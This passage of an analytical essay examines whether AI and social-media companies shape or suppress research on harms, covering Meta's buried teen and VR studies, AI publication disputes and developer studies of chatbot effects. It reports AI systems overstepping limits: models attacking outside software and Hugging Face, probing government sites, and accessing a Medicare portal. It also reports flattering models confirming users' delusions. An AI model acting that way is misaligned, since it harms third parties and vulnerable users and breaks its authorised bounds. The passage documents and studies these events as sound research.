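- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Manipulation here means distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess a hazard that it no longer tracks in its own framework. But signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only if that helps control the risk. OpenAI could be testing persuasion thoroughly without the public learning the results. On a strict definition, that would be closer to suppression than to agenda shaping, although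 the regulator would have the findings.

The code also asks developers to look for other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. Emotional dependence could qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

California's law, signed in September 2025, is narrower. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. The single-incident requirement excludes most harm from chatbot use, because a hundred people seriously harmed after separate long conversations with the same model would count as a hundred incidents. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE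 Act.

A separate California law from the same year, on companion chatbots, covers some of those people. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they refer people to crisis services. These counts will be useful, but they won't show whether a chatbot made anyone's condition worse.

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, well before the code or the California law existed, so the companies did not simply copy the legal lists. Legislators may have borrowed the developers' categories, in which case the companies shaped the public agenda much as the sugar foundation did when federal officials planned research on tooth decay. The evidence for this is much weaker than in the sugar case, however, because governments and academics had their own reasons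 to worry about weapons and cyberattacks, and nobody has published a line-by-line comparison like the one Kearns and colleagues made.

Whoever wrote the list first, it now has legal force, which gives even a well-meaning company a reason to leave emotional dependence for later.

### Are frightening hazards good advertising?

Some critics think that developers prefer dramatic hazards because these make their products look impressive. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a version of this argument in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same hype. Saying that a model could help design a weapon implies that it is extraordinarily capable, whereas saying that it makes lonely people lonelier implies only that it is a bad product.

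The launch of Astra gives this argument some support. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and the next sentence says it is the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Through a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI also sells approved security teams a version of Astra that will do more cybersecurity work, so evidence that Astra can break into a browser also shows those customers what they would be paying for.

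But the companies have lost money and time because of these findings. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet its stricter safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for tightening the company's controls further. One was Astra, and the other was a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems. By then, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

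When OpenAI released Astra, it also withheld from ordinary customers much of the ability that its announcement advertised. In the company's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a known type of flaw, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, which the company says takes significant computing power.

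On September 28, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. If the report is right, a safety test stopped a product that OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to sell.

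This seems unlikely to be marketing, since a company that only wanted to look powerful could have announced the danger and sold the model anyway. OpenAI also published unflattering findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that put Astra through simulated hacking tests. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when it had not been told whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the internet was explicitly banned.

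Still, the costs don't prove that developers choose hazards without regard to commercial interest. An agent that ignores its limits is dangerous, but it is also a worse product, because businesses don't want software that deletes their files or spends their money without permission. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also faced angry outsiders and possible legal trouble, so caution had become the better commercial choice. By then, cyberattacks and misalignment had already affected another company.

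OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, which shows that it will act on a harm that makes its product look foolish as well as on one that makes it look formidable. But it had no release test for flattery, and users found the fault. The fairest comparison is with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI shelved. The company had spent years building tests for the hazard involved, and by the newspaper's account it found the fault itself before any customer had used the model.

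## Leaked documents, court filings and staff accounts

Frameworks and system cards record what a developer has agreed to look for, but not whether it has withheld findings. Evidence of withheld findings comes from leaks, lawsuits and former employees, and most of it concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### Meta's research on teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, leaked a large collection of internal documents, including unpublished research by the company's staff on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. The finding that drew the most attention was that about a third of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that critics were using the disclosures to build a "false narrative", and his head of global affairs denied that the company commissioned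 research and then hid it.

A survey that asks teenagers what made them feel worse can't establish the cause. Meta had already tried a better method in 2020, when its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), a Reuters story in The National. Lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta allege that the company then ended the work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative", although an employee privately insisted that the result was valid. They also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The study became public in November 2025,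 when the lawyers quoted documents that Meta had been obliged to give them.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone said this part was a pilot and showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it (International Business Times UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026)). The objection is reasonable, since participants know they have given up Facebook. But a flawed pilot is usually a reason to improve the method, and the lawyers allege that Meta dropped the question instead. The pilot could also have made Facebook look less harmful than it is, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that short breaks tend to understate harms that build up over years. When the story appeared, the public could read only the sentences that Meta's opponents had picked from the underlying documents.

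If the allegation is true, Meta suppressed the pilot's result by keeping it private, and shaped the research agenda by cancelling the work that would have followed.

In the autumn of 2018, Facebook employees proposed a public audit of features, such as autoplay and endless feeds, that might encourage compulsive use. They wanted outside experts to take part and considered Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist, but some worried that he would recommend changes the product teams would not accept. Duffy (2026) reported for CNN, in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*, that Meta never carried out the audit. The company said its other research on the subject had led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers. The proposal became public in February 2026 through the same litigation that exposed Project Mercury.

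Meta also had a policy argument for secrecy. A senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, because Haugen's leak had shown him how easily people could misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). His concern is reasonable, since a company that studies its own faults gives critics more to quote than one that does not study them. But that concern is harder to reconcile with Meta's treatment of outsiders. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, unredacted documents record an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health, while the company rebuffed its own employees' efforts to study the question.

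### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers sent a disclosure to Congress and two federal regulators, alleging that the company had blocked, altered or deleted research on the safety of its products. Much of it concerned the company's virtual reality headsets. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), an employee estimated in 2017 that 80 to 90 percent of the people in some virtual rooms were below the minimum age.

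Jason Sattizahn, one of the two who testified to a Senate subcommittee, had surveyed headset users. In Sattizahn (2025), *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, he says 44% reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Among women, 47% said harm in virtual reality had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of men. He says Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says that when research in Germany found that underage users were receiving demands for sex acts and nude photographs, the company told him to erase the evidence.

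The other witness, Cayce Savage, led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she says that a company lawyer told her what she could and couldn't study, and that she was told not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing. She says she cannot give the percentage of children who were harmed because Meta would not let her find out. She believes the company avoided counting underage users because American privacy law would have required it to remove them. Meta bought the headset business in 2014 but, by her account, had no researcher dedicated to children's safety in its virtual reality software until 2022.

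Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" built on selected examples, and said it had developed various protections for young users. It has also said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. That could explain why the company destroyed recordings of children, since the law restricts what it may keep about them, but not why it would remove questions about anxiety from a survey of its users in general.

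Both witnesses have strong views about Meta and want Congress to regulate it, and neither statement includes the research plans and reports a reader would need to check it. But their accounts agree on the main points, and both date the tighter controls to the months after Haugen's leak. AFP, citing the *Washington Post*, says documents show that Meta then introduced new rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children, race and harassment. Savage doubts that she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later. If the witnesses are right, exposing Meta's hidden research led the company to let its staff do less of it.

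### What the lawyers advised

The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court read four internal documents that Meta wanted to keep confidential as communications with its lawyers. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of lawsuits in California. According to her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, researchers relayed legal advice to remove parts of a study that showed the company knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. Another document covered lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

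The law does not protect legal advice that helps a client commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams decided that this exception applied and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She added that she had found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for suspicion, and had not decided whether Meta did anything wrong. Meta described the exchanges as routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025)).

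Meta appealed and lost in July 2026, though the appeal judges held only that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had supported Meta in the case. Federal judges in California have been less willing to order the disclosure of such documents. In January 2026, one found that the crime-fraud exception did not cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In May, Judge Peter Kang protected messages in which Meta's lawyers urged the company to alter a slide deck, but ordered it to produce the original slides (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). The states suing Meta should therefore be able to see what changed in the slides, though perhaps not the reasons for the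 changes.

It is well established that lawyers advised researchers to limit their work, but not whether, or how often, the researchers complied. A verdict might have settled that question. However, Meta settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion in September 2026 (Law360's *In re*), and settlements usually end a case without findings on such questions.

### Why Meta's record bears on AI developers

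These cases concern social networks and headsets. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the California lawsuits, questioned whether Sattizahn's evidence on virtual reality belonged in a trial about social media (Daily Journal). These cases relate even less directly to chatbots.

Meta is also an AI developer, and nothing suggests that its lawyers apply different rules to its AI teams. The conditions that made suppression possible are also common across the industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology products collect data about their users as they run, so a company is likely to notice harm in the course of ordinary business, whereas most manufacturers have to look for it. Researchers at these companies typically sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. All of this applies to a company that stores millions of chatbot conversations. Families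 have also begun to sue chatbot developers over the deaths of relatives, which gives those companies' lawyers the same reason for caution.

The comparison has limits. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that AI companies have become much more secretive about their safety research since 2020, but she also notes that some of their leaders talk openly about the dangers of their products, which tobacco executives did not do. She mentions a cynical explanation, that warnings make these leaders look like the only people who can solve the problem. Meta's record is evidence of what a technology company may do once research on its users becomes a legal liability. Whether AI developers have done the same has to be judged from their own cases, which are fewer and less well documented.

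### Google

The best-known case at Google was a dispute over publishing a paper, not over hidden data. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside Google on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names. She objected and set conditions for staying. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper overlooked relevant work and did not meet the company's standards.

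Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Gebru was fired for refusing to retract published work, but their reference list dates the paper to March 2021, three months after she left Google. Google tried to suppress the paper before publication and failed. The paper drew mostly on research that was already public, and the dispute made it famous. If the dispute did lasting damage, it was probably by making other employees less willing to write something similar, which is difficult to observe.

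In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Employees told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to publish work that competitors could exploit or that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with rivals. A person close to DeepMind replied that it did not block papers on security flaws. Protecting trade secrets is a normal commercial motive with little bearing on hazards, but hiding an unfavourable comparison could keep customers from learning that another model was safer. Outsiders cannot tell how many papers each motive stopped.

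### OpenAI

In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economists, such as results on job losses. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* repeats *Wired*'s claim that at least two employees left over the issue. One was Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In a farewell message he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* contrasts this reluctance with a report OpenAI published claiming that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

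OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, because it sells the technology, also has to take responsibility for the outcomes and work on solutions. This could mean publishing less bad news, or delaying weak results until someone has checked them. Unlike the account of Project Mercury, the reports do not describe a particular finding that OpenAI withheld, so they are evidence of the atmosphere at the company more than of a suppressed study.

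According to eWeek, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very advanced AI, said when he left in October 2024 that he could no longer easily publish on every subject he cared about, though he also said that some limits on publication were reasonable in a company. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to an already public paper co-written by Helen Toner, then a member of the company's board, that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's (Fortune, 2024).

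In a more recent case, OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on September 10, between ten days and six weeks later. Delaying a finding counts as suppression, though a company may need part of that time to establish what happened. An early, incomplete warning would have been more useful to the government than an early draft of an economics paper is to most readers.

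### What developers disclosed themselves

Developers also published damaging findings in 2026 without a court forcing them to. Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. OpenAI published an account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alongside reports by outside investigators, and later disclosed that agents had probed American government websites. These disclosures led to investigations and, in OpenAI's case, interrupted training. They are evidence against the idea that developers routinely hide embarrassing findings.

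These disclosures would be stronger evidence of openness if the companies could easily have kept quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and a company whose agents hack someone else's computers has to assume that the victim may notice. When a model makes some of its users more isolated, nobody outside the company is as well placed to notice, because each user sees only their own conversations. The companies had also promised to monitor cyberattacks and loss of control, so they had staff looking for these hazards and procedures for reporting them.

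The disclosures suggest that developers' openness depends partly on the type of harm. Developers were frank about sudden incidents that had outside victims and involved subjects they already treated as serious. The disclosures don't show how they would treat a slow harm visible only in their own logs.

### How much remains hidden

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several ways a technology company can influence science. It can suppress internal research, publish only the favourable part, design studies that are unlikely to find harm, choose which academics get money or data, and obstruct the rest. They write that the leaks so far are "likely indicative of a much larger volume of suppressed research".

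The number of buried studies that have become public can't alone show how many exist, because the estimate also depends on how likely a buried study is to come out. If the public has learned of ten buried studies and half of all buried studies come out, there are about twenty in total. If only one in fifty comes out, there are about 500.

When two separate sources have exposed the same company's files, their overlap could help estimate how many hidden studies exist. Suppose a leak reveals 20 hidden studies and a later lawsuit reveals 20. If ten appear in both, each source seems to contain about half of the total, which would be around 40. If only one appears in both, the total is nearer 400. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. Nobody seems to have done this for Meta, but Project Mercury, a study from 2020, is suggestive. Haugen's 2021 leak, the biggest in the company's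 history, did not bring the result to public attention, and a lawsuit did so four years later. This supports Bak-Coleman and colleagues, though one study is not enough to estimate a rate.

Even a lawsuit does not expose everything promptly. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* that the plaintiffs complained Meta had first listed more than 73,841 documents as legally protected, then produced them months after the evidence-gathering stage closed. The lawyers were also looking largely for harm to young people, so they could have missed research on other harms.

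Other considerations weaken the inference. Companies leave many studies unpublished because the results are dull, so an unpublished study is not necessarily a suppressed one. Meta is also an unusual company to generalise from, since years of litigation have let its critics search its files. AI developers have had fewer leaks, which might mean that they have less to hide or that their employees find it harder to speak. OpenAI's treatment of departing staff is a reason to suspect the second. For years it asked them to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The public learned of this in 2024 because one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told a journalist. OpenAI then said that it would not enforce the agreements.

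Withheld facts sometimes come out without a leak. In a joint study of the 2020 American election, academics tested how Facebook's feed affected users. It later emerged that Meta had run 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced such content during the study. Meta had an obvious public-spirited reason for the measures, but the paper's reviewers did not know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody is measuring the pollution.

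Leaked documents, court filings and staff accounts reveal buried findings more readily than studies that nobody began. The exceptions in Meta's files exist because somebody tried to raise a question and met resistance. Employees wrote a proposal for the 2018 audit, Sattizahn saw questions disappear from his survey, and Savage remembers being told not to investigate. The eight years in which Meta employed no specialist on children's safety in virtual reality are closer to ordinary neglect, and outsiders know about them mainly because the person who eventually got the job testified.

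Research that was never done is hard to detect, but much of what Meta's former researchers describe is research they could not do. This may reflect how Meta worked after 2021, or researchers may be especially likely to resent being kept from doing their jobs.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest ways to find out how many company studies go unpublished. Journals could require ethical approval, and perhaps registration, for companies' experiments on people, which would give some idea of the number. Governments could require companies to disclose what experiments they run, even if the results stay private, much as medical regulators do for drug trials. Such a register would help outsiders identify studies that were run but never published, though not those that managers rejected before they started. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also recognise that forcing companies to publish their internal research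 could discourage them from doing any, and a company that ran no experiments would have none to disclose.

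## Developers' own studies of harm to chatbot users

Some developers now study how their chatbots affect people, and have published unflattering results. The paper counts by Strauss and colleagues missed this work because their data stop in March 2025. That month, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two papers on the emotional use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published several more studies since. But most of these studies count worrying conversations or test how well the model responds to them, and few can show whether a chatbot harmed anyone.

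### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

A randomised trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI came closest to testing cause and effect. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, enrolled 2,539 American adults and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to receive daily prompts on personal subjects, receive daily prompts on impersonal ones, or choose their own topics. Only 981 people completed the study.

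Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or "problematic" use. On average, they were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out that holidays or the time of year explain both changes.

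People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than people who had started at the same level and used it less. These differences were small. The largest was in emotional dependence, which was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of extra daily use (roughly the gap between an average user and a fairly heavy one). Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as much as a cause. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that people who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more.

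The trial tested one design choice that might keep people talking, an engaging voice. Participants who had it averaged 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.35 minutes of those who typed. When Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent equal time with ChatGPT, the engaging-voice group was less lonely than the text group and scored 0.11 points lower on dependence.

Holding time equal removes part of the effect that matters, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. If an expressive voice makes people talk for longer, and longer use makes them more dependent, then the extra time is one of the ways the voice does harm. The comparison shows whether a minute with the engaging voice is worse than a minute of typing, but a parent or regulator would want to know whether people given the engaging version end up worse off overall, including any harm from the extra minutes. Phang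 and colleagues do plot the unadjusted changes for each group, but the main results in both papers adjust for time.

The trial also contained nobody like the users in the news reports. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and saw none. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for six hours a day.

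### Heavy users in the logs

Phang and colleagues looked for heavy users among ChatGPT's ordinary customers, concentrating on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with the model. Anyone who ranked among its top 1,000 users by number of messages on a given day joined a group of "power users", which the researchers compared with a random sample of voice users. A language model checked more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling a user by a pet name. No employee read the conversations.

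Most of the roughly 6,000 power users, who were mainly English speakers, almost never showed any given sign. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users changed little, while small groups became either more or less emotionally involved. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' own lives caused the changes.

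They also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did so. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on the website, so it probably missed many of the people the study was about.

These papers are good evidence that OpenAI did not avoid the subject. They reported that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional use, and that the heaviest users in the trial had the worst outcomes. Phang and colleagues urged other researchers to study such users directly, because a platform-wide average would hide them.

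They also explained that they did not experiment on ordinary customers because they believe people should know about, and agree to, any experiment on their emotional well-being. That principle is sound, but it makes harm slower to study than popularity. A month later, OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users and learned that they liked it. A company can run such a test within days, while a study of harm requires volunteers, consent forms and months of work.

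### Counting users in crisis

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI became the first large developer to publish estimates of how many of its users show signs of a mental health emergency. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one of these groups.

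ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the TechCrunch report *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025). Of 800 million users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000.

OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially, because small errors in detection can greatly change the count of a rare event. Suppose that seven users in every 10,000 show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches six of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others will flag about 16 people, more than twice the true number. A detector that raises no false alarms but misses half the cases will flag three or four. OpenAI says it accepted some false alarms in order to miss fewer people, but it did not publish the error rates needed to correct the figures.

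Most of the post is about how well the model responds. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 responses to serious situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a fair number of individual judgements were debatable. In automated tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the new model's responses met OpenAI's standard, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5.

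Like the release tests for Astra, these ratings cover what the model writes, so they can't show whether ChatGPT contributes to the crises. The weekly percentages don't show that it does, either. In American government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

OpenAI says that mental health symptoms exist in every society and that a growing user base will include people who have them. This is accurate, but citing this other cause can make it seem that a product's design is not to blame when nobody has studied the design.

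Researchers would need a comparison to find out whether chatbots contribute to mental illness. They could follow new users and similar people who don't use chatbots for a year, and count how many in each group seek treatment. Developers could also use their existing records. OpenAI knows when it released each version of its model and who used it, so it could check whether signs of mania became more common among the same people after a change that made the model more agreeable. This check would be imperfect, because other things change at the same time and illness can take months to develop, but it would address causation. None of the studies that OpenAI has published on the subject includes such a check.

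### Anthropic and the missing delusions

Anthropic's first large study of the subject, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), had a limited aim. It analysed about 4.5 million conversations with the company's Claude chatbot, which its privacy tool Clio sorted without showing individual chats to staff. About 2.9% were "affective", meaning that the person was seeking something like advice, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

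Claude resisted what the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, mostly to protect the person's safety. Anthropic also rated the mood of users' messages and found that it usually improved slightly between the first three and the last three. Anthropic said this suggested that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns, but noted that people may describe a problem at the start and use more neutral language later.

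Anthropic stated that its report did not examine delusions, conspiracy theories or extreme use, and that it could not study dependence because it did not follow individual users over time. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the report the company's first formal acknowledgment that people use Claude for emotional support. The report was useful as a description of typical use, but less so for understanding the people at greatest risk, who are not typical users.

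Seven months later, Anthropic published a study that looked for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three ways a chatbot might weaken a person's judgement: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own moral judgement, and taking over decisions that ought to reflect their values. Claude itself rated each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe.

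About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Claude rarely invented facts in these cases. More often it agreed with the user, and it confirmed some users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Many of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation and then asked for another.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In roughly 720 of the conversations they studied (0.048%), users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could see a harm only if the person mentioned it in the same conversation.

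Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. An overall average therefore depends more on how much people use Claude for programming than on how it treats a person who asks whether to leave a partner.

Two findings were awkward for the company. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than usual, and developers use people's preferences to train their models. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models caused the rise, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

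Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one step of a human's rating. Accuracy is hard to judge from this figure because the scale has only four steps. A program that always answered "mild" would also be within one step on every conversation except the severe ones. A filter applied before the rating also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated.

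Anthropic says in *Disempowerment patterns*, its summary of the paper, that AI's influence in these areas is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but the study measured potential for harm, and a conversation with no sign of harm is not necessarily helpful.

Anthropic has also examined a million conversations to see what personal advice people want. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that about 6% of the conversations asked for such advice, most often about health or careers. Anthropic's study again describes what people ask for, without following up on what happened to them.

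### What the studies leave out

| Study | Under-18s | Clinical outcomes | Comparison with non-users | Design that raises engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT trial, 2025 | Excluded | None, only questionnaires | None | Engaging voice against neutral voice and text |
| OpenAI log analysis, 2025 | No separate figures | None | None | Not tested |
| OpenAI crisis estimates, 2025 | No separate figures | None, though clinicians rated the model's responses | None | Not tested |
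| Anthropic emotional use, 2025 | Adults-only service | None | None | Not tested |
| Anthropic weakened judgement, 2026 | Adults-only service | None | None | Indirectly, through users' ratings |

The gap on teenagers is the most striking, because the best-known lawsuits concern them. Anthropic requires users to be 18, which limits what it can learn. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, so it has records of how teenagers use ChatGPT, yet its October estimates give no breakdown by age. Caution is reasonable because a trial on children needs their parents' consent and OpenAI may not know a user's true age, but these concerns apply less to a count that OpenAI already makes for all users.

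Clinical outcomes are harder to obtain. A developer has no access to medical records and would need volunteers willing to link their records to their chats, probably through a hospital or a national health service. A comparison group of non-users, however, needs no special data. Fang and colleagues list the lack of one as a limitation, and Phang and colleagues say they would improve on this if they ran the trial again.

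These studies exclude some harms by definition. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as harmful only if it affects how people understand the world or act on their values. Losing the ability to steer by the stars, for example, would not count for somebody with satellite navigation. This definition is reasonable for a study of judgement, but it means their work does little to fill the gap on deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard found in developers' documents.

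### Who raised the question, and when

Outside researchers raised these harms well before developers published on them. In 2022 Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a study of mental health harms among people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to look after. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a medical journal whether chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. In August 2024 Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, both at MIT, warned of "addictive intelligence". Pataranutaporn later worked on the trial with OpenAI.

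| Date | Researchers, press and courts | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Study of dependence on Replika | |
| August 2023 | Østergaard asks about delusions | |
| August 2024 | Warning about "addictive intelligence" | OpenAI discusses emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card |
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son | OpenAI is collecting conversations for its research on emotional use |
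| March 2025 | | OpenAI and MIT publish their two papers |
| May–June 2025 | *Rolling Stone* and the *New York Times* report on users with delusions | Anthropic publishes its study of emotional use |
| August 2025 | Parents sue OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son | OpenAI promises better safeguards in long conversations |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI announces a 120-day plan |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of crisis |
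| January 2026 | | Anthropic publishes its study of weakened judgement |

Lawsuits probably did not prompt the research with MIT. OpenAI was already gathering conversations in October 2024 and surveyed users in mid-November, and the trial must have taken time to plan because it needed ethical approval and a pilot. The suit against Character.AI was filed only that October, and the first to blame OpenAI for a user's death came ten months later. OpenAI's testers had also noticed signs of attachment to GPT-4o in 2024. Outside researchers mattered more at this stage, since Fang and colleagues cite the Replika study among their reasons for measuring dependence.

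Pressure on OpenAI increased greatly in August 2025, when the parents' suit became public and people wanted to know how a teenager could discuss suicide with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company was strengthening its safeguards so that they would remain reliable in long conversations. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the company's plans for the next 120 days, including stronger protections for teenagers and advice from more than 90 physicians. OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis eight weeks after that. Some of this work was under way before the suit, so the dates alone can't prove that the suit caused OpenAI to publish the estimates, but it very likely at least sped up their publication.

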